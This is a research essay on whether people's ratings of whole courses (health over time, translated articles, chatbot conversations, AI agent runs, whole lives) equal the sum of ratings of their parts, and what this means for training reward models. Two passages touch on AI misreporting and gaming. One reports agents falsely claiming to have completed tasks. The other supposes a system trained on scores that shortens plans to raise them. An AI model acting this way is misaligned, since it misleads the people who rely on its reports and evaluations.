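Bleichrodt and Filko (2008) argue in *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time* that comparing sums with wholes is a poor way to test additivity, because the comparisons assumed that people discount future health at a constant rate. There is plenty of evidence that they don't. If a researcher uses the wrong rate, the sum will differ from the rating of the whole even if the person's values are additive, and the difference won't show what went wrong.

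They also argue that rating a state and rating a course are different tasks. It takes much more effort to weigh sixty years than to judge a single condition, so people may simplify the longer task in ways they would not simplify the shorter one. This seems a good explanation of why many students in Jacko and colleagues' experiment said they had difficulty imagining the difference between one year in a state and ten.

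Bleichrodt and Filko's remaining objection concerns the standard gamble, which tends to give weights that are too high. This error enters the rating of a whole course once, but it enters the sum through every state, so they expect the sum to exceed the direct rating, as it usually does. The argument works only if the error is larger for separate states than for a mixed course. If the gamble added 0.05 to every weight, the average weight of the states over the course and the rating of the whole would both be 0.05 too high, and there would be no gap. The gamble's error also can't explain the gap of 0.04 in the annual comparison, because that study used the time trade-off, which has biases of its own. Later papers, such as *QALYs without bias?*, develop corrections for both methods.

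### A test that needs no sum

Bleichrodt and Filko instead tested a condition that people's choices must satisfy if their values are additive. The condition is called generalized marginality. In their example, a life has three periods, and a person compares gambles that give an even chance of one life or another:

| Gamble | One life | The other life |
|---|---|---|
| A | good, good, poor | poor, fair, poor |
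| B | fair, good, poor | fair, fair, poor |
| C | good, poor, poor | poor, very poor, poor |
| D | fair, poor, poor | fair, very poor, poor |

A and B offer the same chances in the middle period, half good and half fair, and the last period is always poor. They differ only in the first period, where A gives an even chance of good or poor health and B gives fair health for certain. If values add up, the middle and last periods cancel out. A person who finds A and B equally good must then think that

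½·V1(good) + ½·V1(poor) = V1(fair)

where V1 is the value of a state in the first period. C and D come from A and B by making the middle period worse in the same way in both. The middle and last periods cancel again, and the comparison reduces to the same equation. Someone who is indifferent between A and B must therefore be indifferent between C and D.

But a person could reasonably prefer C because it offers a chance of some time in good health, while both lives in D are fairly bleak. For this person, good health in the first period is worth more if the middle period is bad, which is an interaction.

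The test avoids the problems with comparing sums and wholes. It needs no discount rate, because each period can have its own values, and all its questions are of the same kind. It also allows for people who treat a 10% chance as if it were larger or smaller. Because choices between gambles depend on how much better one life is than another, researchers can use them to distinguish a product of stage scores from a sum, which they can't do with a plain ranking of lives.

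Bleichrodt and Filko interviewed 60 students, whose median age was 22, about lives made up of three 20-year periods. They used four health states, from full health to moderate problems, printed on coloured cards. A computer offered each student a series of choices between two gambles, adjusting the probability until the student was roughly indifferent. Each test repeated this procedure after changing one period, as in the step from A and B to C and D. If a student's values were additive, the probability should have stayed the same.

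The group's median probabilities in the two parts were very close in all three tests, and none of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.60). The study was large enough that it would probably have detected an average shift of 0.08.

The individual answers were much less consistent. After excluding three students, Bleichrodt and Filko counted how often each of the other 57 students' answers shifted by more than a threshold. The strict threshold was 0.08. The lenient one was 0.13, which allows for imprecise preferences as well as the rounding in the method.

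| Tests violated, out of three | Students, threshold 0.08 | Students, threshold 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| One | 12 | 13 |
| Two | 22 | 21 |
| Three | 19 | 11 |

Even with the lenient threshold, 45 of the 57 violated additivity at least once. Bleichrodt and Filko conclude that imprecision alone cannot explain so many violations.

Some of this movement was surely noise. When the students answered two of the questions again at the end of the session, the correlation between their old and new answers was 0.63 for both questions. If raters were perfectly additive but this unreliable, their answers to the two parts of a test would have a correlation of perhaps 0.63. The actual correlations were 0.27, 0.30 and 0.52, so answers moved much more in two of the tests than they did when questions were simply repeated, and only a little more in the third.

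Bleichrodt and Filko also tested a weaker condition, utility independence, which requires only that a person's choice between gambles doesn't depend on a period that is identical in all the lives on offer. With the lenient threshold, 35 of the 57 students violated it in at most one of four tests. If it holds and generalized marginality fails, a life's value is a product of scores for its periods. A developer would then need only twelve scores, the same number as for a sum, to value all 64 possible lives with four states and three periods. Some students may have satisfied the condition only by ignoring the identical period to make the question easier, though the researchers kept the two parts of each test apart to discourage this.

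### What an average hides

The contrast between groups and individuals also appears beyond these students. *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles over time* (Tsuchiya and Dolan, 2005), a systematic review, found that the duration and order of health states affect the values individuals give them, but that the QALY's assumptions hold much better for group averages.

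Average ratings can look additive even when individual students' ratings don't. Suppose that when the middle period gets worse, one student's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The average stays at 0.5, so the pair looks perfectly additive. If the shifts were random errors, averaging has correctly removed them. But if one student really cares more about early good health when the middle of life is bad, and the other cares less, the average describes neither of them.

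To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to repeat both parts of a test and check whether the same people shifted in the same direction. Bleichrodt and Filko repeated only one part of one such test, so we can't tell from their data how many of the violations reflected stable preferences. But the two minorities in Krabbe and Bonsel's study suggest that some people have real and opposing preferences.

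Reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many raters. If the interactions differ in direction from rater to rater, they will partly cancel in the data, and even a holistic evaluator that could represent them will learn something close to a sum. More ratings of the same kind would only increase its confidence. It could still predict average ratings very well, as Kuppermann and colleagues' regressions did, so the usual checks might not reveal the problem. To learn the interactions, the model would need data on which rater made each choice, or on the person it was advising.

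Health economists face the same issue when they produce one set of weights for a whole population. *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation* describes using the same weights for everyone as a simplifying assumption. Whether that assumption does harm depends on the decision. Kuppermann and colleagues thought that it might be reasonable to derive a population's average values from ratings of separate states, but that doctors advising a particular patient should ask her about the whole sequence. A health service choosing between two treatments for thousands of people may need only the average. The nurse with two thirty-year plans is in the patient's position, and by the same reasoning should be asked about each plan as a whole.

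### What a course of health leaves out

The states in several of these experiments came from a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The worst state in Bleichrodt and Filko's experiment was moderate problems with all of these except mobility. A student could read a description of sixty years in a few seconds, and it contained nothing about whether the person had married, raised children, finished a book or thought the time well spent.

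A course of health gives only the level of health in each period and the order of the periods, which Velleman thought was not enough to judge a life. The people in the two marriages he compares could have the same scores on all five health dimensions in every year. So even if average ratings of health are additive, average ratings of marriages may not be.

People may still imagine these things when the description leaves them out. Jacko and colleagues warn that their students may have made unknown assumptions about the states, such as what was causing the pain. A student who imagines twenty years of poor health in midlife might likewise think of the children she couldn't look after, while another thinks of a desk job he could still do. They would then be rating different lives, and some of their apparent disagreement about how health adds up over time could come from what else they imagined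 in those lives.

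## Experiments on texts, conversations and recorded behaviour: excerpts against the whole

Raters who judge a course of health have to imagine most of it, but they can see all of a news article, a chat or a recording of a computer program at work. Researchers can therefore show people an excerpt, show the same people or others the whole, and check whether the judgments differ.

### Translations judged by the sentence and by the article

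In 2018, researchers at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as a professional translator, meaning that raters' scores for the two did not differ significantly. The raters had scored one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that this had hidden a difference, so in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* they ran a new comparison of translations from the same two sources.

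Eight experienced professional translators compared human and machine translations of Chinese articles into English side by side. Each translator judged whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences, and isolated sentences in random order. Four translators also saw the Chinese and chose the version that expressed its meaning more adequately. The other four saw only the English and chose the version that was better written.

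| Question | Raters saw | Chose human | Chose machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 |
| Meaning | Articles | 104 | 74 | 22 |
| English | Sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 |
| English | Articles | 99 | 44 | 57 |

Raters slightly preferred the machine translation for meaning when they saw single sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred the human translation for meaning when they saw whole articles (p < 0.05). They preferred the human translation for the quality of its English in both cases. On English quality, they chose the human version about as often with whole articles as with single sentences, but they chose the machine version less often and declared more ties.

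A stronger preference for the whole doesn't prove that an article is an organic unity. If the human version were a little better in most sentences, raters might miss the difference in one sentence and notice it over eight, even if the article's quality were just the sum of its sentences' quality. The translation errors are better evidence. Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where the verdicts on sentences were mixed but raters strongly preferred the human version of the whole. One was a six-sentence story about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw a single sentence might object to "Twitter", but would probably accept either of the other names. A reader of the whole story can't tell that all three names refer to the same app, which is a fault in the sentences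 taken together.

The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of reading whole articles, because the sentences and articles were separate samples from the same collection of news stories. The researchers also discarded four translators' verdicts on sentences because those translators had read some of the same articles in full. This left only two translators per question for the sentences, so some of the shift could come from who was judging. Agreement between translators was also poor, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

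Läubli and colleagues also assumed from the start that the human translations were better. Their experiment shows that seeing whole articles changed the raters' verdict, but the evidence that the new verdict was right comes mainly from examples like the app's name. The machine had translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep that name consistent. A system that reads the whole article first need not have this weakness, so the size of the gap is out of date.

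The annual Conference on Machine Translation changed its evaluations in 2019, when it began showing some raters each document's sentences in their original order. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators read documents and mark each error, with five points off for a major error and usually one for a minor error. The translators clearly preferred human translations, and they ranked the systems quite differently from crowdworkers in earlier ratings.

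The result is still a sum, but its parts are now rated in context. This works for the app if the rater marks the second name as an error. The rater then has to decide whether the third name is a new error or the same one again, which carries the same risk of double counting as the redeemed marriage. An instruction can settle this for names, but it is harder to write one for an article whose sentences are all accurate and whose emphasis is wrong.

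### Conversations rated reply by reply and at the end

Conversations also allow a comparison between judging along the way and judging at the end. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of rating chatbots. In most of them, a crowdworker chatted with a bot for six turns each. In one method, the worker chose between two bots' replies at every turn, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. In another, people read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. A third did the same with conversations in which each bot had talked to itself. In the last two, the worker rated one bot at a time, marking each reply and then scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

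The researchers used each method to compare a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, with three alternatives. One was the same model without a rule that made its replies at least 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Another was much smaller. The third was the same size but had no training on dialogue. These are the rates at which the standard version won when the question was which speaker people preferred:

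| Alternative | Two bots, each turn | Two bots, whole conversation | One bot, each turn | One bot, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best at detecting every difference. Side-by-side comparison detected the difference in length, perhaps because long and short replies look so different together. The difference in size had little effect on ratings under any method, though the effect was slightly clearer when people judged whole conversations. Choosing at each turn was by far the best way to detect the lack of dialogue training. When raters were asked which speaker sounded more human, the standard version won 93% of conversations rated turn by turn, but only 54% of comparisons between finished conversations.

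This last result counts against the expectation that the whole is more revealing. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading the whole transcript afterwards. But the turn-by-turn raters had taken part in everything said so far, so they were rating each reply in context rather than as an isolated excerpt. The gap is also smaller than it looks in the table, because the 93% figure treats whichever bot won more turns as the winner of the entire conversation. Counting each turn separately gives 82%.

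Choosing between two bots' replies at each turn can also hide faults, because the resulting conversation is a mixture that neither bot would have produced alone. If one bot repeats itself every few turns, the worker may have rejected the first instance, so the next one won't look like a repetition.

A higher win rate is also not necessarily more accurate. Smith and colleagues expected the standard version to be better, so they treated a larger margin in its favour as greater sensitivity. This is reasonable when the other bot has no dialogue training. It is less clearly reasonable when the bots differ in reply length, because people might choose longer replies for looking thorough.

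In the same study, ratings of later replies predicted the final score better than ratings of earlier ones. Smith and colleagues read this as a possible recency bias, but it could also be sensible to give later replies more weight, since the first couple of turns were mostly greetings. When the researchers compared batches of data collected at different times, the single score for a whole conversation was the least repeatable measure, even though the conversations were only twelve messages long and could be reread in a minute.

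### How little is sometimes enough

Psychologists have found that people can judge a good deal from brief observations of behaviour. Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, combined 38 results from clinical and social psychology. In each, people judged someone after seeing or hearing less than five minutes of their behaviour, and researchers compared the judgments with an objective outcome, such as whether the person was lying. The average correlation was 0.39. For an outcome with even odds, this is roughly equivalent to being right about 70% of the time. Judgments based on under half a minute of behaviour were no less accurate than those based on four or five minutes.

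The finding about length comes from comparing studies that also differed in what people were predicting, so it doesn't prove that more footage of the same person would have been useless. But the general result has held up well enough that a developer could reasonably ask why raters should ever read to the end.

Ambady and Rosenthal's follow-up, *Half a Minute* (1993), comes closer to testing excerpts against a whole. Strangers watched silent clips of 13 university teachers, 30 seconds in total for each, and rated qualities such as warmth and confidence. A combined score from these ratings correlated at 0.76 with the ratings the teachers' own students gave at the end of term. One explanation is that good teaching shows in every minute. Another is that the students had also formed an impression in the first half-minute and never revised it. In that case, we could infer little from the strangers'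 ratings about what the students had learned, even though those ratings predicted the students' own.

*Reliability and Validity of Nonverbal Thin Slices in Social Interactions* (Murphy and colleagues, 2015) compared behaviours such as gaze and nodding in short slices with the same behaviours over entire interactions. Slices represented gaze and nods well, and for some behaviours the first minute and a half was adequate. Other behaviours were harder to capture.

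Simple arithmetic explains why a slice can do so well. Suppose that a teacher's warmth in any minute is a stable personal level plus a random fluctuation. Let T be the variance of the stable levels across teachers and M the variance of the fluctuations from minute to minute. The correlation between the average over n minutes and the average over a full lesson of N minutes is then

r = √[(T + M/N) / (T + M/n)]

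If the two variances are equal and the lesson lasts an hour, a one-minute excerpt has a correlation of 0.71 with the whole lesson, and a five-minute excerpt has a correlation of 0.92. If teachers have no stable level (T is zero), the correlations fall to 0.13 and 0.29. An excerpt represents the whole when the quality being judged is stable throughout.

The formula also assumes that the quality of the whole is the average quality of its minutes. A lecture may be excellent in every minute and still contradict at the end what it claimed at the beginning, and the contradiction isn't visible in any single minute. The app with three names is a similar case, because its fault also lies in how the parts are arranged.

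An excerpt can also miss something important that lies in a single part rather than in how the parts are arranged. If a program deletes the wrong folder at one step out of a hundred, a rater who sees ten consecutive steps will usually see nothing wrong. Rating every step would reveal the mistake, but rating a sample probably would not.

Thin-slice research mostly concerns people's traits, such as warmth, dominance or anxiety, which one would expect raters to be able to judge from short excerpts. One page of the nurse's plans might show whether the adviser writes clearly and takes her seriously. It would not show that the savings in one chapter were already spent on the house in another.

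### How model judges fare as texts get longer

Most recent work on very long material tests AI models as judges, with people supplying some of the correct answers. This work is relevant because a holistic evaluator is also an AI model acting as a judge, and it may not use all of a text even when given the whole.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models and general-purpose models on choosing the best of several long responses, which averaged about 3,000 tokens. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time in four of the five categories and half the time in the fifth. The best overall score was 74.9%. Except in a category of mathematical problems, other AI models supplied the correct answers, so the score mostly measures agreement between models.

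Huang and colleagues' planted-error test doesn't depend on these labels. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made pairs that differed in one inserted passage, which was false or harmful in one version and acceptable in the other. GPT-4o, which gives its verdict as text, became worse at choosing the acceptable version as responses grew longer, and was weakest when the error was in the middle. A reward model that outputs only a score was less affected by length but did best when the error was near the end. The test covered only two models, neither recent. Even so, a false statement is about the easiest thing to score separately, and both models weighted it differently depending on its position. An evaluator can therefore depart from additivity for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

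In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of long texts with those of human experts. The texts included research reports, surveys and stories, and averaged about 9,250 tokens. The researchers tested eight models or model settings, with and without scoring guides and reference answers. The best combination agreed with the experts 67% of the time, and the average was 56%. Guessing between two texts would give about 50%.

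Length alone did not explain the failures. Accuracy fell with length in some of the collections, but not in creative writing, and medical reviews showed no clear pattern. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response contained about 12,000 tokens of relevant-looking chemistry but only a few sentences on the actual difficulty. A model judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. Each section might look good on its own, but the human experts noticed that the sections together did not answer the question.

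The experts did not always agree, which limits how well any judge could do. For one collection of research reports, they agreed 68% of the time. For another, two experts scored each document, and the reliability of their averaged score was 0.76, or about 0.61 for a single expert after the standard correction. In the creative-writing collection, a pair of stories went into the benchmark only if annotators agreed by at least two to one and by a clear margin, so the stories on which people's tastes really diverge are missing.

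*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. A model can process such a text whole, or it can read one segment at a time, updating a summary as it goes. The researchers gave the judges the original text and two records of how a model had kept its summary, one with irrelevant material added, information dropped or updates skipped. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the better record 74.75% of the time.

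The benchmark compares whole and segmented reading by the model under evaluation, so it doesn't show which way of reading makes a better judge. Human raters, however, can't choose between the two. Nobody holds a novel in mind word for word, so a rater who "sees the whole" of a very long record is judging from memory, with the same risk of having lost the decisive detail.

Tang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two records to see whether the judges would stick to their choice. The judges were fairly consistent when one record led to a wrong answer. When both led to the right answer and only the quality of the process differed, they tended to favour whichever record came first. Many also became inconsistent beyond 32,000 tokens. It seems much easier to judge whether a long process succeeded than how well it went.

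### People judging complete runs of an AI agent

The closest thing to a long course of action in this literature is a run by a computer-using agent, an AI system that clicks, types and issues commands to complete a task. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps as successes or failures. Three annotators judged each run independently, and each had to go through every screenshot, action and written thought. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided.

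This work took roughly 800 human hours, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final collection. At that rate, 100,000 labels of the same quality would take nearly 80,000 hours. The researchers make the same point, and for their own training data they used verdicts on which several AI judges agreed.

People found a substantial minority of the runs hard to judge. The researchers built a set of 284 hard cases from the runs on which annotators had disagreed, plus some others. Many were false successes, in which the agent claimed to have finished a task it hadn't. The best AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of all runs correctly but only 69.7% of the hard ones. Since about 70% of the hard runs were failures, a judge that marked every run a failure would have done about as well on them.

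Sun and colleagues varied how much of each run the AI judges saw. The judges normally saw the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Replacing the five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while removing the text lowered it by 7.2 points on average. A few screenshots were therefore enough, provided that the judge also had the full text. But the agent wrote that text, which helps explain why a confident closing claim misled so many judges. Changing the screenshots still reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness, and these errors cancelled out only in the average.

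Agreement among people can be much higher when the question is narrow. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently labelled 216 complete agent runs as safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. They agreed on 210, or 97%, and an AI judge gave the same label on 202 of those 210. Based on the three agents' overall safety rates, about a third of the runs were probably safe, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed only about 56% of the time.

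The annotators judged each case against written criteria. In one case, a user asks the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the office credentials" and the card used last time. The agent passes only if, before trying to book, it notices that it doesn't know who the product leads are or which account to use. A careful reader can check this from the record. The annotators did not have to decide how bad it would be to buy tickets for the wrong people, or whether an assistant that asks too many questions is worse than one that sometimes guesses.

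Some of these judgments did require the whole run. In one category, a user splits a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. The harm lies in the combination, as in Moore's examples of wholes that are worse than their parts, so an excerpt would contain nothing to object to. The benchmark doesn't report human agreement separately for this category, but with only six disagreements overall, people must have handled it well. So people can recognise how steps interact across a complete course of action if someone tells them in advance what to look for.

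The criteria are not the only possible reason for the difference between the two benchmarks. The OSReward runs came from real applications and websites, while the other runs used simulated tools, and three people are less likely to be unanimous than two. Giving the same runs to two groups, one with specific criteria and one with a general question, would show how much the criteria contribute.

### Overall goodness and longer spans

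None of these raters were asked how good the whole was overall. The translators judged meaning and English, and the annotators of agent runs judged success or safety. OSReward comes closest to a graded verdict on a course of action, because its annotators also rated each successful run for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the user's intent. The best AI judge scored 63.5% at reproducing these grades, averaged so that rare grades counted as much as common ones. This was far below its accuracy on plain success, and the tasks were ones that an agent finishes in one session.

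Smith and colleagues asked raters whom they would prefer to talk to "for a long conversation", but the raters had only a dozen messages to judge from. Their answers were therefore forecasts, much like the guesses raters of short clips make about what comes next. The longest period in any of the human studies is the term in *Half a Minute*, and the students who gave the final ratings had experienced that term themselves. Nobody asked the users of the computer agents a year later whether the work had been worth doing.

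Raters could probably agree on narrow questions about the nurse's two plans if they had time to read everything. They could check whether a plan's budget spends the same money twice, or whether the plan has her retraining full time in the year she has a baby. A developer might try to cover overall goodness by asking enough such questions. This was possible in *LPS-BENCH* because AI systems could draft the criteria for a booking or a file transfer and experts could check them. For thirty years of someone's life, somebody would first have to decide which criteria matter and how much each one counts when they conflict, and that decision is most of the judgment the raters were supposed to supply.

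## Experiments and surveys in which people judge whole lives

Psychologists have studied how people judge whole lives by asking them to rate short paragraphs, each describing a life from childhood to death. A rater can read one in under a minute. The paragraphs cover every stage of life, whereas some two-stage excerpts leave out middle age, but they give each decade only a few words. People's ratings differ in a regular way from what they would get by adding up the value of each part of the life. It is much harder to tell whether the raters have noticed something about lives or taken a shortcut.

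### Five more pleasant years

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies of how a life's ending affects how desirable people think the life is. LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* retells one of the stories used. Jen, who never marries or has children, is extremely happy all her life and dies instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some participants read that she died at 30, others at 60. In another version, she lives five more years, which are pleasant but less so than the earlier ones.

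People judged Jen's total happiness to be the same whether she died at 30 or at 60, even though the longer life had thirty more years of extreme happiness. Psychologists call this duration neglect. Adding five years of milder happiness made her life seem worse. Diener and colleagues named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. They also found that people rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for some years that were still bad, but less so. They named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. Both effects were weaker when the moderate years came in the middle of a life instead of at the end.

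One can compare these findings with three simple rules by giving each year an invented score: 8 for a wonderful year, 4 for a pleasant one, −4 for a moderately bad one and −8 for a terrible one. The last column averages the scores of the most intense year and the final year.

| Life | Sum | Average | Peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wonderful years | 240 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 wonderful years | 480 | 8 | 8 |
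| 30 wonderful years, then 5 pleasant | 260 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 15 wonderful, 5 pleasant, 15 wonderful | 260 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 30 terrible years | -240 | -8 | -8 |
| 30 terrible years, then 5 moderately bad | -260 | -7.4 | -6 |

The sum does not match the results of any comparison. The average predicts the right direction for longer lives and for both kinds of added years, but it implies that the position of the moderate years makes no difference. The peak-and-end rule implies that moderate years in the middle of a life have no effect. Combining the average with some extra weight on the ending would fit the results best.

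Stories like Jen's could show how much averaging and the ending each contribute to people's judgments. Five pleasant years lower a life's average quality by 0.57 if they follow thirty wonderful years, but by only 0.31 if they follow sixty. If people are averaging, the extra years should therefore lower their rating of the longer life by about half as much, whereas if they are judging by the ending, both ratings should fall equally.

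Either way, if raters judge plans for the nurse as people judged Jen's life, a plan that ends at the height of the nurse's career would score higher than the same plan with an extra page about five quiet, pleasant years. The developer could raise the score by deleting that page. An AI system trained to write high-scoring plans could do the same, and the developer could not tell from the scores whether it had shortened the description or the good part of her life.

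### News that comes too late

Rozin and Stellar (2009) added events after the person's death. They gave 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania eighteen life histories of two to four sentences each. The first and last were the same story, about a man called Jerry who works hard, raises two children, goes fly-fishing, retires at 65 and dies at 75. The students rated each life from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how good the life was for them personally and how much total happiness and total unhappiness it contained.

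Two of the other characters, Alex and Jose, each had a shorter and a longer story. Alex discovers a drug at 35 that cures a painful disease, and people praise him until he dies. In the longer version, researchers find after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects and has done more harm than good. Jose is a political activist whose government jails him as a traitor at 35, and he stays in prison, in terrible conditions, until he dies. In the longer version, his country comes to see him as a hero and a martyr after his death. The students read both versions of each story at different points in the series and could not look back at their earlier answers.

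Disgrace after death lowered the rating of Alex's life, and recognition after death raised the rating of Jose's. Even with the recognition, Jose's life averaged only 41, compared with 68 for Jerry's. It ranked second to last of the seventeen different stories, so the version without the recognition must have ranked last.

One can explain these ratings without accepting, as some philosophers would, that what happens after a death can affect how good the life was. The birth defects are partly a fact about what Alex did while he was alive, which the students only learned late. The recognition is similarly evidence that Jose had been right.

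The answers about happiness are harder to defend. They moved in the same direction as the answers about goodness, by about half as much, and the changes were statistically significant. But nothing that happened after Jose's death can have made him happier in his cell. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a good ending may make everything else about the story seem better, or that the students could not set aside knowledge that Jose lacked. Some students may also have understood "happiness" as something broader than how he felt. Whichever explanation is right, the same thing could have affected the answers about goodness. A developer can therefore check raters with a question whose correct answer cannot change. If their answers to it change anyway, she has a reason to discount their other answers, although she won't know by how much.

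Rozin and Stellar also checked whether students had a settled view about posthumous events. If some thought that such events count and others did not, the students who lowered Alex's rating most should also have raised Jose's most. The correlation was 0.16, which was not statistically significant and had the opposite sign from what a settled view would produce. But the check was weak, because the students' two ratings of Jerry's life correlated at only 0.70 within a session of about half an hour, and a difference between two ratings is noisier than either rating.

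Newman, Lockhart and Keil (2010), in *"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others*, asked people to judge moral character rather than how good a life was. In four experiments, people gave heavy weight to how someone behaved at the end of life, even after a far longer period of the opposite behavior. They did so only when the change was intentional and came immediately before death. Carelessly giving too much weight to the last sentence doesn't explain this result, because it should make raters respond to accidental changes too.

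Newman and colleagues think people see a late change of heart as revealing a person's true self. If a miser gives everything away in his last month, people conclude that he was generous underneath all along. The ending then counts as evidence about his earlier years and need not have special value of its own. This inference may be wrong, since the miser may just have been frightened. But it is a belief about facts, so a developer could test its influence by telling raters why he gave everything away.

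### Cold water and ordinary days

Endings also have extra influence on how people remember much shorter experiences. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues (1993), people held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, but less so. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (2025), which recounts the experiment, considers the ethics of doctors prolonging procedures in a similar way.

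The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and then some more. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, held that the value of an episode should be the sum over time of how good or bad each moment feels:

U = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the quality of experience at time t. By this standard the shorter trial is clearly better, and Kahneman concluded that people's retrospective evaluations can lead to absurd preferences.

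The standard seems right for cold water, whatever one thinks of it for whole lives, because the last 30 seconds did not redeem the first 60 or give them a meaning. It also seems right for the film clips in the first study to test the influence of peaks and endings explicitly, also from 1993. According to *From Experience to Memory* (2019), people watched short, plotless clips and moved a slider to show how they felt, and a weighted average of the most extreme moment and the final moments best predicted how they later rated the whole clip. So endings get extra weight even where there is hardly any story for them to complete, and one should expect some of the same in ratings of lives.

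Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results of this kind. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, accounting for about a third of the variation. Duration had a correlation of about zero. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did. In most real experiences the peak, end and average rise and fall together, so a good fit for one rule is only weak evidence against the other. The finding that people neglect duration is firmer, and both rules imply it.

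How much endings influence people's evaluations depends on the kind of experience. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews the limits of the peak-end rule and describes a study with three national samples in which people evaluated whole days. An average weighted by how long each part of the day lasted best predicted their evaluations, and endings hardly mattered. The paper also cites evidence that the influence of peaks and endings fades after some weeks, when people rely more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. However, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found disproportionate effects of peaks and endings in everyday life, using 131,575 reports from 1,889 people.

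Unlike all these people, a rater who reads about Jen doesn't have to remember anything, because the paragraph in front of her states how long the life was. Poor memory can explain why someone forgets how long a hand was in the water. It can't explain why raters score thirty wonderful years and sixty the same, so people seem to have trouble with the summarising itself.

### Telling an organic unity from a shortcut

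Raters might give Jen's longer life a lower score for any of three reasons. They may believe that an anticlimax makes a life worse as a whole, which would make the life an organic unity in Moore's sense. They may have averaged her happiness over the years. Or they may have assumed facts that the text doesn't mention, such as an illness or a disappointment that would explain why her happiness declines at 30. All three would produce the same score, and a reward model would fit it equally well in each case.

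These explanations predict different scores for new lives. If an anticlimax is bad, pleasant years don't lower the score when they come before the wonderful ones. If raters are averaging, pleasant years lower the score wherever they come. If raters imagined an illness, the score should recover once the description rules one out. The developer therefore needs to know why raters gave a low score, and has to vary something other than the life to find out.

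A researcher comparing two versions of a life could start by showing people both. In *Less is better* (1998), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. Students who saw only a set of 24 pieces in good condition offered $33 on average. Students who saw only a set with the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, 9 of them broken, offered $23, although this set had seven more usable pieces. Students who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one, $32 compared with $30. Judging each option without seeing the other is called separate evaluation, and judging them side by side is called joint evaluation.

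The broken saucers had evidently lowered the average quality of the set, and people who saw only that set had nothing to compare it with. When people could compare sets, they did not price this one lower. Replications support the finding. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated another of Hsee's experiments, about the generosity of gifts, in many laboratories and found an effect at least as large as his. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated his original studies and described the replication as mostly successful.

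Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he did not believe reasonable people would say that adding five slightly happy years to Jen's life made it substantially worse. At his urging, the researchers had the same people judge both versions, one right after the other. They still thought the longer life was worse, and Kahneman admits he was wrong.

This rules out the explanation that fits the dinnerware, that people would change their minds if they saw the alternative. It doesn't show that they are right about Jen, because they may have averaged both times. Reading one story after another is also a less explicit comparison than seeing two lives side by side with the five years marked as the only difference. If a preference disappears in joint evaluation, there is good reason not to train on the separate ratings, but a preference that survives may still come from a robust shortcut.

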